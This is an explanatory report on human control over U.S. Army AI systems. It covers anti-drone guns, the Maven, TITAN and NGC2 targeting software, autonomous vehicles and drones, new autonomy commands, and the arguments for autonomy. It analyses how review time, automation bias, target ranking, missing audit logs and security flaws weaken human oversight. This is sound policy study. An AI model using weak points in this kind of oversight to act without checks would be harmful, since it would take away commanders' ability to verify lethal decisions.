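Whether a soldier can approve each shot depends largely on how long the target takes to arrive. If a base's radar detects a drone 2 kilometres away, approaching at 40 metres a second, the drone will arrive in 2,000 ÷ 40 = 50 seconds. That is long enough for one soldier to study the camera picture, check whether any friendly drones are due, and press the button, so the gun does not need to fire by itself.

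If ten drones arrive together, the same soldier has at most about 5 seconds for each. Suppose the software needs 5 seconds to label the drones, and the gun must finish firing while they are still 400 metres, or 10 seconds, from the base. That leaves 35 seconds, or 3.5 for each drone. If the gun takes 2 seconds to turn and fire, and the soldier has to wait for it before moving on, the soldier gets 1.5 seconds to look at each drone. People can press a button in that time, but they will mostly be agreeing with the software's label, a tendency known as automation bias.

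Better design can give the soldier more time to review each drone. If the soldier can review the next drone while the gun is firing at the previous one, that time rises from 1.5 to 3.3 seconds. A second operator roughly doubles it again. A radar that detects the drones at 4 kilometres adds another 50 seconds to the total. All of this costs money, but a designer who goes straight to automatic fire skips several ways of keeping a human in the loop.

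One operator can properly review only a limited number of drones in the time available, and the Army could find that number by experiment. If trials showed that soldiers need 8 seconds to catch a wrong label, the limit would be four drones. With five or more, the Army should either add people or put the soldier on the loop.

Being on the loop doesn't give a soldier more time, however. A gun that spends 2 seconds on each of ten drones will turn to the last one after 18 seconds. By then, a soldier who needs 8 seconds to check each drone will have checked two.

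The gun has 35 seconds and needs only 20 to fire at all ten drones, so it could use the spare time to give the soldier longer to check the doubtful ones. Suppose the software labels seven drones with high confidence and three with low confidence. If the gun shot the seven first and left the other three as late as possible, the soldier would have 29 seconds for those three, or nearly 10 each. That would allow a real check in the cases where a person is most likely to help. But because the software selects those cases, the soldier would not check any wrong labels it gave with high confidence.

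Somebody also has to decide what the gun does if the soldier hasn't answered when time runs out. Perhaps it should fire if it is defending a crowded base under attack, but it should probably hold fire next to a civilian airfield. That choice may affect more lives than the stop button does, and a commander can make it calmly the day before.

The checklist in the Coons-Reed bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, might not apply to this gun, because the bill exempts operator-supervised weapons that fire at materiel to stop "time-critical or saturation attacks". It makes sense not to require approval for every shot in a mass attack, but less sense to drop the requirement for records, which take none of the soldier's time.

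The same bill has a more surprising exemption, for weapons that no human continuously monitors. The defence secretary would first have to review the weapon and find it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, then notify Congress, where any of the defence committees could object within 30 days. This is a fair way to handle the argument that human supervision sometimes makes things worse, because the Pentagon would have to show that this is true for a particular weapon and use, and somebody outside the Pentagon could refuse.

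### When AI starts the action

The need for speed is also leading military planners to look beyond keeping a human in the loop. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine for joint targeting, the official procedures by which the armed forces, including the Army, decide what to fire at. The Pentagon did not publish the document, but Bloomberg News reviewed it and reported on it in a story carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes a move from current practice, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that faster wars and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

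The Pentagon replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This can be accurate without contradicting the doctrine, since the statement describes the present and the doctrine describes a possible future. But the statement isn't a rule, and the Patriot's automatic mode, whether or not anyone calls its software AI, already works differently.

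The doctrine warns the military not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it leaves commanders responsible for what they attack. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. Engineers can't build to a requirement for "human monitoring" because the term doesn't specify what the human must be able to do. The soldier in the ten-drone example, for instance, was monitoring the drones but had time to check only two of them.

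### Widening an agent's freedom task by task

Army Cyber Command, which runs, defends and attacks computer networks, decides more gradually when AI may act first. In April 2026 it began building AI agents for a few jobs, such as data engineer, and has since mapped out a whole cyber protection team of them. Each agent has the same work role as a human and is trained for it. Staff watch an agent perform a routine task, then a governance board decides whether it may do that task unsupervised (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*).

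The people who work with the agents check their output every day and retrain the agents if necessary. "All work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop," the commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October, according to MeriTalk (2026). Under Project Griffin, the Army is also buying software that would respond by itself to intruders on its networks, within limits that a human operator sets.

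This method is attractive because each permission covers one task and follows from a record of performance. An agent that sorts alerts well isn't thereby allowed to disconnect a server. Cyber tools fall outside Directive 3000.09, so the board also provides a check that the directive doesn't. But neither Ceder nor MeriTalk reports what error rate the board would accept, and the checking may be less thorough than it sounds. Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. The staff can't retrace six months of work at a daily meeting, so they must be sampling it or looking mainly at the results.

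The Army could apply the same approach to the anti-drone gun, first letting it fire by itself at one type of drone, in one sector of sky, in daylight, and extending the permission as results came in. Those results would arrive much more slowly than they do for an agent. An agent might complete 300 similar tasks in a week, and if it made no mistakes, its supervisors could be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate was below 1 per cent. A gun may not meet 300 real attackers in years, so most of its record would have to come from trials against drones that the Army chose. The permission should also lapse when the company changes the software or the unit moves somewhere new, because the gun earned its record with the old software and in the old location.

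## Command software that finds and ranks targets

Soldiers who use the Army's command software usually decide about targets many kilometres away, which they know only from what the software has collected and displayed, whereas a soldier at the anti-drone gun can at least look up at the sky. The Army has three main systems of this kind: the TITAN ground station, the Maven Smart System, and Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). This section follows one hypothetical target through them, an enemy rocket launcher parked at the edge of a wood 60 kilometres behind the front.

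### One launcher, three systems

TITAN is a truck that receives battlefield data, including data from space, and uses AI to search it. The Army has ordered eight, according to Axios' *Army taps Palantir for 8 AI-fueled TITAN trucks*. Four are large, with extra room for antennas and processors, and four are smaller and more mobile. The trucks support long-range rocket and missile crews, who cannot see their targets.

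Suppose a satellite passes over the wood and the truck's software flags a shape that looks like a launcher. An intelligence soldier examines the shape and decides whether to report it.

The report goes to a corps headquarters that uses Maven. Maven shows where friendly troops are, along with images and sensor data, according to Al-Monitor (2026). It now receives more than 179 data feeds, according to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson (summarised in GZERO Media, 2026).

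Maven's computer-vision software highlights possible military equipment in images, and an analyst confirms or rejects each object. In a 2020 trial described in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), the program picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm it. Once they did, the system sent a message to a HIMARS rocket launcher.

Once an analyst has confirmed the enemy launcher, proposing a strike on it takes very little effort. In a filmed demonstration quoted in Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*, the Pentagon's AI chief did it with "left click, right click, left click". The software then identifies the friendly unit best placed to attack and suggests how, including which munitions to use, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The user selects a weapon and can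 order the strike from the same system, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

Someone with the authority to do so must still approve the strike. Maven then sends the target data and fire orders to the Army's artillery control system, according to *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET paper on military decision software (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). After the rockets land, analysts use new images to judge the damage.

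In this process, humans decide whether the object is a launcher and whether the Army should attack it. The second decision depends heavily on the first. *Special Report* (Rozouvan, 2026), a Janes article based on conversations with Palantir, describes trials in which a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. Palantir's software can automate the other steps, so that a human approves the target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. The approver may be using a phone, which has room for a picture and a label but not for much of the information an analyst would use to question them.

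The order in which software lists targets also affects human control. If Maven lists 400 possible targets and the staff have time to review 50, they will probably start at the top. They can reject a bad suggestion among those 50, but they are unlikely to notice a more dangerous launcher ranked 300th. So even when the staff must approve every strike, they don't fully control which targets they consider.

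If the enemy launcher survived and drove to within 20 kilometres of the front, where a division's own drones and howitzers can reach it, NGC2 would take over. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes NGC2's four layers: the applications that soldiers use, the data that feeds them, the computers that store and process the data, and the radios and satellite links that carry it. The Army wants all headquarters from corps downwards, and the soldiers under them, to work from the same information.

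A drone films a launcher, and an AI model flags it as a possible target. If the commander orders a fire mission, the order reaches the gun crew through an artillery application. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) also handles supplies and airspace, so the commander might see on the same system that the battery is short of shells or that a friendly helicopter is in the way. This would help the commander make a better decision than a picture of the launcher alone would.

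NGC2 has to work with less computing power as it gets closer to the fighting. Col. Chris Anderson told Heininger that AI at the strategic level has almost no such limits, but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story". The Army also wants soldiers to be able to fine-tune models near the front. This could help a model recognise local vehicles, but two units might then use different versions of what looks like the same tool, and one version's track record would be a poor guide to how the other performs.

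### What the speed figures measure

The three-minute decision at African Lion, an exercise in Morocco, would be 40 to 60 times faster than the old method, which the officer estimated took two or three hours. According to CBS News, the staff used a Palantir platform and worked from Agadir, hundreds of miles from the mock battlefield. But CBS News reported no trial of the old method alongside the new one, and an exercise doesn't reproduce every doubt that can slow a real decision, such as whether a family is still living in a nearby farmhouse.

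In a comparison published by Anduril, soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, fired 26 live howitzer missions with the company's artillery software while other crews used the older system. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) quotes the company's account, in which one team was "struggling with delays" while the other was "firing digitally in seconds". This is evidence that the software sends orders quickly, although it comes from the company selling it. The comparison does not measure how quickly anyone can decide whether an order is right.

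Faster transfer of information seems to account for much of the time that these systems save. Brig. Gen. Cogbill said in 2024 that soldiers using XVIII Airborne Corps' system could pass a target digitally in under a minute, according to C4ISRNET. Without such software, staff have to collect the data, request permission and match weapons to targets by hand. Automating this work can prevent mistakes, since nobody has to retype a grid reference, and it need not reduce the time people have to make judgements.

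The three-minute figure is harder to explain that way. Suppose the old process took two and a half hours, including ten minutes in which people examined the target. Software that eliminated all the other work would still leave those ten minutes. If the whole process now takes three minutes, either people never spent ten minutes examining a target or they now spend less time on it.

Commanders can have their staff use the time the software saves to respond faster or to review plans for longer. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe this choice in ammunition planning, and it also exists in targeting. But they warn that leaders who see how fast the software is may underestimate how many people and how much time a difficult judgement needs.

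### The XVIII Airborne Corps study

The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET study of how XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. The benchmark was a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that many regard as the most efficient in American military history.

Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors, and attended one development exercise in June 2023. They were studying how the military built Maven, so they deliberately left out operational details. The hundredfold difference in staff is between exercises, which end with live rounds fired at practice targets, and a war. The comparison doesn't show whether the smaller cell made more or fewer mistakes. The 2026 CSET paper repeats the figures, citing the earlier study, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

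The study also contains good evidence of human control, because the people using the software understood it well enough to distrust it and had the authority to act on their doubts. Soldiers noticed that one algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. On other occasions, operators switched off algorithms whose accuracy had fallen.

This will be difficult to reproduce across the Army. The corps had years of exercises, with company engineers working alongside the soldiers. For the wider force, the U.S. Army says instructors have been developing an eight-hour practical course for Maven operators. That may be enough time to learn to operate the software, but probably not to learn to recognise when a classifier has started to fail in fog.

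### A thousand decisions an hour

Army leaders hope that Maven will help units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour. Probasco specifies that these include decisions to dismiss targets as well as to choose them, so the goal isn't 1,000 strikes an hour. The study doesn't report that anyone has achieved it.

At 1,000 decisions an hour, one falls due every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people share the decisions equally and do nothing else, each person has 72 seconds per decision. Other ways of dividing the work leave less time.

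| How the cell divides the work | Time for each person's check |
|---|---|
| All 20 people work alone, each on a different target | 72 seconds |
| Two people check every target | 36 seconds |
| Five people check targets while 15 do other jobs | 18 seconds |
| One commander approves or dismisses every target | 3.6 seconds |

In 72 seconds, a trained analyst can compare the image with the label "rocket launcher", see when the satellite took the image, and check whether a second sensor also detected a launcher. The analyst can also check the map for a nearby school or hospital. If the picture is sharp, the analyst has a good chance of noticing that a supposed launcher is really a logging truck.

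In that time, the analyst can't send a drone back for another look or get an answer from a patrol that knows the area. The analyst also can't find out who has moved into the farmhouse since the last map update, or carefully re-estimate how many civilians the strike might kill. The check can catch conflicts between pieces of information already on the screen, but it is much less likely to catch something missing from all of them.

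If most decisions are easy, the staff have more time for the hard ones. The 20 people have 72,000 seconds of working time between them in an hour. If they dismiss 900 objects at 30 seconds each, they use 27,000 seconds and have 45,000 left for the other 100, or seven and a half minutes for each. This is the best case for the goal, because the software would remove routine work and let people concentrate on possible strikes. But the staff must still dismiss the right 900. And if a single commander has to approve the remaining 100 within the hour, the commander has 36 seconds for each, however carefully the staff have prepared them.

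People may not use even the time they have to check the software's results. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that staff may cross-check less because they assume the software has already done it. Showing a confidence score does not reliably fix this, because classifiers can give wrong answers with high confidence. A model trained on pictures of tanks in a European winter may also fail in a desert, often without alerting anyone.

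Manson reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards. That is one every 17 seconds, around the clock, and the Army's hourly goal is nearly five times that rate. Processing a target does not mean striking it, but Manson argues that the work leading up to a commander's decision now moves so fast that the ability to verify it is eroding, according to GZERO Media.

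Admiral Brad Cooper, whose command ran the American campaign against Iran, said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Both he and Manson could be right, because a commander can make every final decision and still have no practical way to check the information behind most of them.

As with the anti-drone gun, the Army could measure how long a proper check takes and limit the queue accordingly. If each check took five minutes, 20 people could check 240 targets an hour, less than a quarter of the Army's goal.

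### How NGC2 moved from two prototypes to one data layer

The Army began NGC2 with two competing designs. In July 2025 it announced a prototype agreement with a team led by Anduril (U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025)), which then worked with the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado. Lockheed Martin led a second team with the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. Anduril's team built its data layer from scratch, while Lockheed's started from an earlier network upgrade called C2 Fix, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* (2026).

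Both divisions tested their versions in repeated exercises, and the companies made changes between exercises. On 22 June 2026, the Army chose Anduril to lead a common data layer for the whole system. The layer combines Anduril's Lattice software with Palantir's Foundry and tools from a smaller company, Raft, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Lockheed still leads the work at the 25th Infantry Division, but it now helps install Anduril's data layer there, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026).

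Soldiers mostly see the applications, but every application gets its information through the data layer beneath it. If that layer passes on the launcher's location and label without the original image, the commander's application has no image to display. Decisions about data formats, made long before anyone nominates a target, can therefore limit what a human is able to check.

About 10,000 soldiers from the 4th Infantry Division tested NGC2 in the Mojave Desert for ten days in July, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Army leaders called the test a success and said the system was ready for other units. The division's commander, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, was more measured, calling the system "functional but not optimized" in U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026).

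The hardware performed poorly in the heat, and soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water. They were also using new drones that nobody had yet connected to NGC2, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*. Early problems are normal in a prototype, but both of these affect the commander's judgement. A drone outside the network could be watching the launcher, or a bus beside it, while the commander's map shows neither.

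The system has continued to expand since the test. III Armored Corps in Texas was receiving the basic layers by September. The October contract with Anduril extends the data layer to I Corps, whose units in the Pacific may be thousands of miles apart with unreliable communications. Nine companies are building applications to run on the system (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

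The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. GAO found that the Army had no detailed schedule of which units would get the system in which year. The Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, thinks even five years is too slow and told senators that it should take two or three. He argues that an enemy who can find and strike targets faster will win. But a shorter timetable would leave each division less time to learn where its models go wrong, as XVIII Airborne Corps learned with its own.

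### The security memo

Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, wrote in a memo about the NGC2 prototype on 5 September 2025: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing." Chiulli added that the Army couldn't verify that the software was secure. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need, and no log recorded what they did. The platform also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities still to be assessed.

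Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because an enemy could probably gain lasting, undetected access. The memo also criticised an apparent "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", according to ExecutiveGov.

These flaws affect human control as well as secrecy. If someone moved the launcher's recorded position by 300 metres, to the farmhouse, the commander could review the target carefully and still approve the wrong one. Without a log, investigators couldn't tell whether the software had made the error, a soldier had mistyped the position, or an intruder had changed it. Open access to such software was avoidable, since Maven already restricted data by a user's role and clearance, according to Probasco.

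Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that the team had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. A Palantir spokesperson said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". That statement covers only Palantir's own platform, while Chiulli was assessing the whole of NGC2, including other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Reuters that the memo was part of a process for sorting and fixing vulnerabilities. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the Army said it had mitigated the risks.

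Garciga has a point, since reviewers are supposed to find flaws in a prototype, and the Army deserves credit for having one of its own officials describe them so plainly. By August 2026 the Army was scanning new software continuously, and every application had to pass code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers used it, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Army Cyber Command had also been assessing the system's defences during the tests.

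An auditor could easily check the logs by picking a fire mission at random from the latest exercise and asking the Army to show who saw the target, who changed anything about it, and who approved it. If the Army could show this within a day, that would answer Chiulli's complaint about users better than saying the risks are under control.

### Are the services building the same thing twice?

In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme and, in effect, the central system in its plan to connect the armed forces. Writing for CSIS, Bondar and Mande complain that every service is nevertheless building its own system on top of Maven or beside it. The Navy has Project Overmatch and the Air Force has its Advanced Battle Management System. The Army has a Maven contract but is developing NGC2 separately. They also criticise the Pentagon for putting most of its effort into connecting old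 equipment. Bondar and Mande would prefer one government-owned system that could work with any company's drones.

The Army answers that NGC2 reduces fragmentation by replacing separate systems for artillery, supplies and airspace with shared data. An officer at V Corps also presents Maven and NGC2 as parts of the same effort. Work with Maven in a 2026 exercise was "directly informing" the Army's future command system, according to DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*. Bondar and Mande themselves partly support having both systems, saying that Maven was built for intelligence and targeting and would struggle to plan missions or manage thousands of drones.

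This is a reasonable defence of having NGC2 inside the Army, but it doesn't address the complaint about the other services, whose drones and missiles the Army will need in a Pacific war. In May 2026 the Army brought companies together at Fort Carson for Operation Jailbreak, to make their systems exchange data through open interfaces. Bondar and Mande call it a step in the right direction but only a patch.

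A single system would remove some of the points at which information can get lost, but it would also spread a wrong label to everyone at once. Separate systems can reveal a possible error when they label the same object differently, provided they don't all depend on the same sensor and the same model. If TITAN passes a report of the launcher to Maven and Maven passes it to NGC2, the last commander needs the original image, the time it was taken and any doubts the first analyst recorded. The Army could require every connection between the three systems to pass on this information.

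## Weapons and robots that can act by themselves

When an officer approves a strike in Maven or NGC2, a gun or rocket crew usually does the shooting. The Army is also putting software into the weapons themselves, where it can take over some of the crew's work. How much control the crew keeps depends on which parts of its work the Army automates.

### Four functions

Navigation software finds a weapon's route and steers it around obstacles. Recognition software picks out objects in camera or radar data and labels them. Tracking software keeps the sensor or the gun on an object as it moves. Engineers can automate any of these three functions, or the decision to fire, without automating the others.

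| System | Driving | Recognising targets | Tracking and aiming | Decision to fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, a 2019 design for armoured vehicles | Crew | Software | Software | Gunner, with a palm switch |
| ULTRA, a robot vehicle the Army tried out in Morocco | Software | Operator | Operator | Operator, by remote control |
| Bullfrog, an anti-drone turret due for Army tests | Vehicle crew | Software | Software | Soldier for each shot, or software under supervision |
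| Patriot in automatic mode, already in service | Crew | Software | Software | Software under supervision |

ATLAS automates far more of the shooting than ULTRA does, although only ULTRA is described as "fully autonomous". *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, a paper published by the National Defense University, recommends that anyone who calls a system autonomous specify which functions are autonomous, what limits apply to them, and how those limits will work in practice.

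### Armoured vehicles

ATLAS left the gunner to choose which object to aim at and whether to shoot. The XM30, which the Army is developing to replace the Bradley fighting vehicle, may not have a gunner. Both competing prototypes have a crew of two, a commander and a driver, while the Bradley has three, according to The Vanguard USA's *XM30 Bradley replacement prototypes reach Army testers*. The commander will presumably have to direct the vehicle and operate its 50 mm cannon. Software that searches for targets would help a great deal, but a commander doing both jobs would have less time than a gunner to question what the software finds.

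The Army wants the option of sending the XM30 forward with nobody inside. *The U.S. Army's XM-30 Mechanized Infantry Combat Vehicle*, by Feickert and Holcombe, explains that "optionally manned" means the vehicle can be operated by remote control. A person would still decide when to fire, but only while the radio link worked. The Army must decide in advance whether the cannon stops firing when the link fails.

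It is also not yet known whether the XM30's commander will approve each shot at a drone or only supervise, because the Army has not picked a weapon for shooting drones down. The Army plans sensors that use AI to detect and track drones, but in September 2026 it was still unclear whether the XM30 would have its own anti-drone weapon. Both manufacturers expect the Army to hold a separate competition for one.

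The XM30 will also carry attack drones. General Dynamics plans to fit its version with the Switchblade 300, a loitering munition (a small drone that can circle before diving on a target), and American Rheinmetall plans to use a version of the Coyote. So one vehicle may have three weapons, each with a different division of work between soldier and software.

All of this is at the prototype stage. Soldiers at Fort Hood, Texas, are due to try the vehicles in an evaluation that could finish by March 2027. Feickert and Holcombe expected the Army to choose a winner in mid-2027, while General Dynamics hopes for a decision in spring. Gen. Troy Denomy, who oversees the programme, has said the Army may choose neither if no clear winner emerges. The trials would be a good time to measure how often a two-person crew catches a wrong label, because the crew stations will be much harder to change once production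 starts.

### Weapons against drones

The soldier's role in counter-drone systems ranges from answering an alarm to supervising a gun that fires by itself. The robotic sentries in the U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026) are at the low end of automation. They would use cameras, microphones and small tethered drones to watch an area and send automatic alerts to the command network. A soldier would have to decide what to do about each alert.

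The Bullfrog is at the high end of autonomy when a soldier only watches it fire, and so is Patriot in its automatic mode, although Patriot is meant to stop aircraft and missiles, not small drones.

Funding for counter-drone systems is likely to grow. The Pentagon's drone request for fiscal 2027 includes $14.4 billion for them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. The Pentagon has also told officials to treat slow approvals of these systems as an operational risk, according to a release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

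### Armed robots and attack drones

At the Morocco exercise, ULTRA drove ahead of the soldiers towards the line of fire, but its operator decided where it went and what it did there. The mines it can lay are an exception to this control, because they can go off long after the operator has turned to something else. However, Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover mines.

CBS News also saw a prototype quadcopter armed with a nine-millimetre rifle. Lt. Col. Leonguerrero said that there are already systems that decide when to fire with no human in the loop, but he would not say whether any had been used in a real operation. Patriot's automatic mode fits his description, so his remark doesn't prove that the Army has an attack drone or ground robot of this kind.

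The Army is buying attack drones in much larger numbers than robots. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme aims to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. ExecutiveGov reports that the Army expects deliveries of tens of thousands in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. Most drones now in use worldwide still need a person to fly them over a radio link and pick the target. But a software update can give a cheap drone new functions, so the Army will need to track which version each unit is flying.

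### The Army's orders for 2028

On 1 October 2026 Adam Telle, the acting Army secretary, ordered the Army to create a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, or FASCOM. He also told the Army's chief buyer to put one office in charge of buying its priority autonomous systems, and to field several types no later than fiscal 2028, which ends on 30 September 2028. His list includes combat vehicles, supply boats, reconnaissance systems, machines that clear minefields, drones and robots that work alongside crewed vehicles, and "fires", the Army's term for artillery, rockets and missiles (Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026)).

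Telle wants drone and robotics specialists in every unit that could use them, and he told planners to work out how autonomous systems fit into six kinds of unit, from armour to engineers. The specialists could matter as much for human control as the new headquarters does. XVIII Airborne Corps caught failing algorithms because its soldiers knew the software well, and a unit without such soldiers would have to rely on the software company to catch such failures.

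Two weeks after Telle's order, Gen. Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, announced that the Army would create FASCOM by redesigning the Futures and Concepts Command, and that a three-star general would lead FASCOM. The Army had activated the Futures and Concepts Command only in February, according to Defense Daily's *LaNeve Redesignates Army’s FCC To Be New Futures and Autonomous Systems Command*. FASCOM's staff will therefore be reorganising while they work towards the 2028 deadline.

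Their early work is a set of experiments with large Army formations, listed in MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026). I Corps will try an autonomous fires battery and a company of autonomous boats, III Corps an armoured reconnaissance company, and V Corps a company for breaching obstacles. XVIII Airborne Corps will test uncrewed aircraft for surveillance and transport. In Korea, Eighth Army will let attack helicopter pilots directly control the sensors on uncrewed aircraft to find targets beyond the horizon, with the pilots still in charge of the attack.

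The fires battery is harder to judge from its name, and the Army did not specify in its announcement which of the four functions the battery would automate. Its launcher trucks could drive themselves to a firing point while soldiers in a command post choose every target and order every launch. This would protect crews from enemy counter-fire, and Directive 3000.09 would not require senior review. If the battery instead chose targets from sensor data and fired on them itself, the Army would need that review.

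Hegseth's statements point to the first version for now. On 30 April he told senators that AI would not make lethal decisions on the battlefield, but he would not directly answer whether that would always be so. The Army could remove the doubt by publishing which functions it intends to automate for each item on Telle's list. An enemy would gain little from learning that a soldier still has to order the launch.

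### Project Agincourt and the Autonomous Warfare Command

Telle was acting on a speech Hegseth had given the day before. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters meant to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across all the services. He also announced Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to prepare for the command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Owen West, the director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, lead the project. It is named after the 1415 battle in which English archers with longbows defeated a larger French army. Hegseth expects cheap drones to defeat expensive tanks and ships in a similar way.

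The Pentagon plans to discuss the command's powers with Congress by 31 December 2026 and to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. It aims to set up the command on 1 October 2027, the first day of fiscal 2028. Each service will also have its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). FASCOM seems the natural candidate for the Army's component, but an Army spokesman had no information on how the two commands would relate.

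Until then, the office that runs Agincourt holds most of the practical power. Hegseth created it in June with the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). Its authority covers ground robots, smaller drones, swarming software and counter-drone systems, but not existing major weapons programmes. It sets safety standards for the systems it covers, oversees their operational testing, decides when they are ready for mass production, and can halt the fielding of any of them. It has no authority over how commanders use them in operations.

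The power to halt fielding is a safeguard, but Hegseth gave it to the same people he made responsible for getting drones to the troops quickly, in a memo that calls speed of execution "paramount". A director who stops an unsafe robot will miss a delivery target, so the safeguard depends on that director's willingness to report problems with the office's own work.

Congress has doubts about the new autonomous command, and its funding is at risk. The Pentagon asked for about $54 billion in fiscal 2027 for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received about $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts. Hegseth said this group would help launch the command. Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up money was to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass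 by simple majority.

That bill now looks dead. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said its $350 billion for defence "is not going to happen", although about $100 billion might (Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*). In December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that the large version was probably no longer viable (Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*). The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had said that without the bill the department would consider giving up some costly conventional weapons to keep funding drones.

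The legal position is better for Hegseth. The president can create a combatant command without a new law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, as the National Law Review explains, and Trump re-established Space Command in 2019. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Senate committee's defence bill would authorise a similar command with narrower buying powers, but the House bill has no such provision. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support in the defence bill as tenuous. If no law passes, Vincent reports, the project's leaders expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has. Congress can therefore limit the command's budget and powers more easily than it can prevent its creation.

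Some critics think the design is wrong whatever Congress does. Mark Cancian of CSIS would prefer an agency like the Missile Defense Agency, which develops a system and then hands it to the services. He thinks letting a distant headquarters take over drone operations would be a very bad idea, because they have to be closely coordinated with the troops on the ground (The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project*). He is surely right about armed drones, since a commander nearby is the officer most likely to know that a friendly patrol has moved into the search area.

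### The case for more autonomy

Bondar and Mande make the best-known military argument for autonomy in their CSIS paper. Today's drones and ground robots need a continuous link to an operator to navigate, identify targets and fire. Jamming, hills or distance can cut that link, and most of the machines then crash or wander off course.

Jamming is a strong argument for automating navigation, so that a drone can get past the jammer. It also supports automated tracking, which would let the drone finish an attack on a target that an operator had picked before the link failed. Neither function requires the drone to choose what to attack. The jamming argument for letting it choose applies only to targets that nobody could see beforehand, such as a rocket launcher hidden behind the jammers. The Army would then have to let the drone choose, send people, or leave the launcher alone, and in some wars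 sending people or leaving it alone could lead to many deaths.

A shortage of people is the next problem. A typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander, according to Bondar and Mande. Even at three people per drone, an attack with 1,000 drones would need 3,000 people. Software that flew the drones and watched the sensor feeds would do most of this work, and a commander would still approve the targets. Defending against many drones at once can justify automating the firing as well, because a soldier facing ten incoming drones has only a second or two for each.

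Robots also keep soldiers away from danger. 1st Lt. Vincent Gasparri, who leads an innovation team in the 173rd Airborne Brigade, estimated that two robots replaced about 40 people in one exercise in Morocco. This is one officer's estimate from an exercise, but even a much smaller reduction in the soldiers needed would be worthwhile, because breaching an obstacle under fire is among the most dangerous things they do. The soldiers were safer because the robots could go forward without them. Letting the robots fire without a remote operator's decision would have made the soldiers safer only if the link to the operator had failed.

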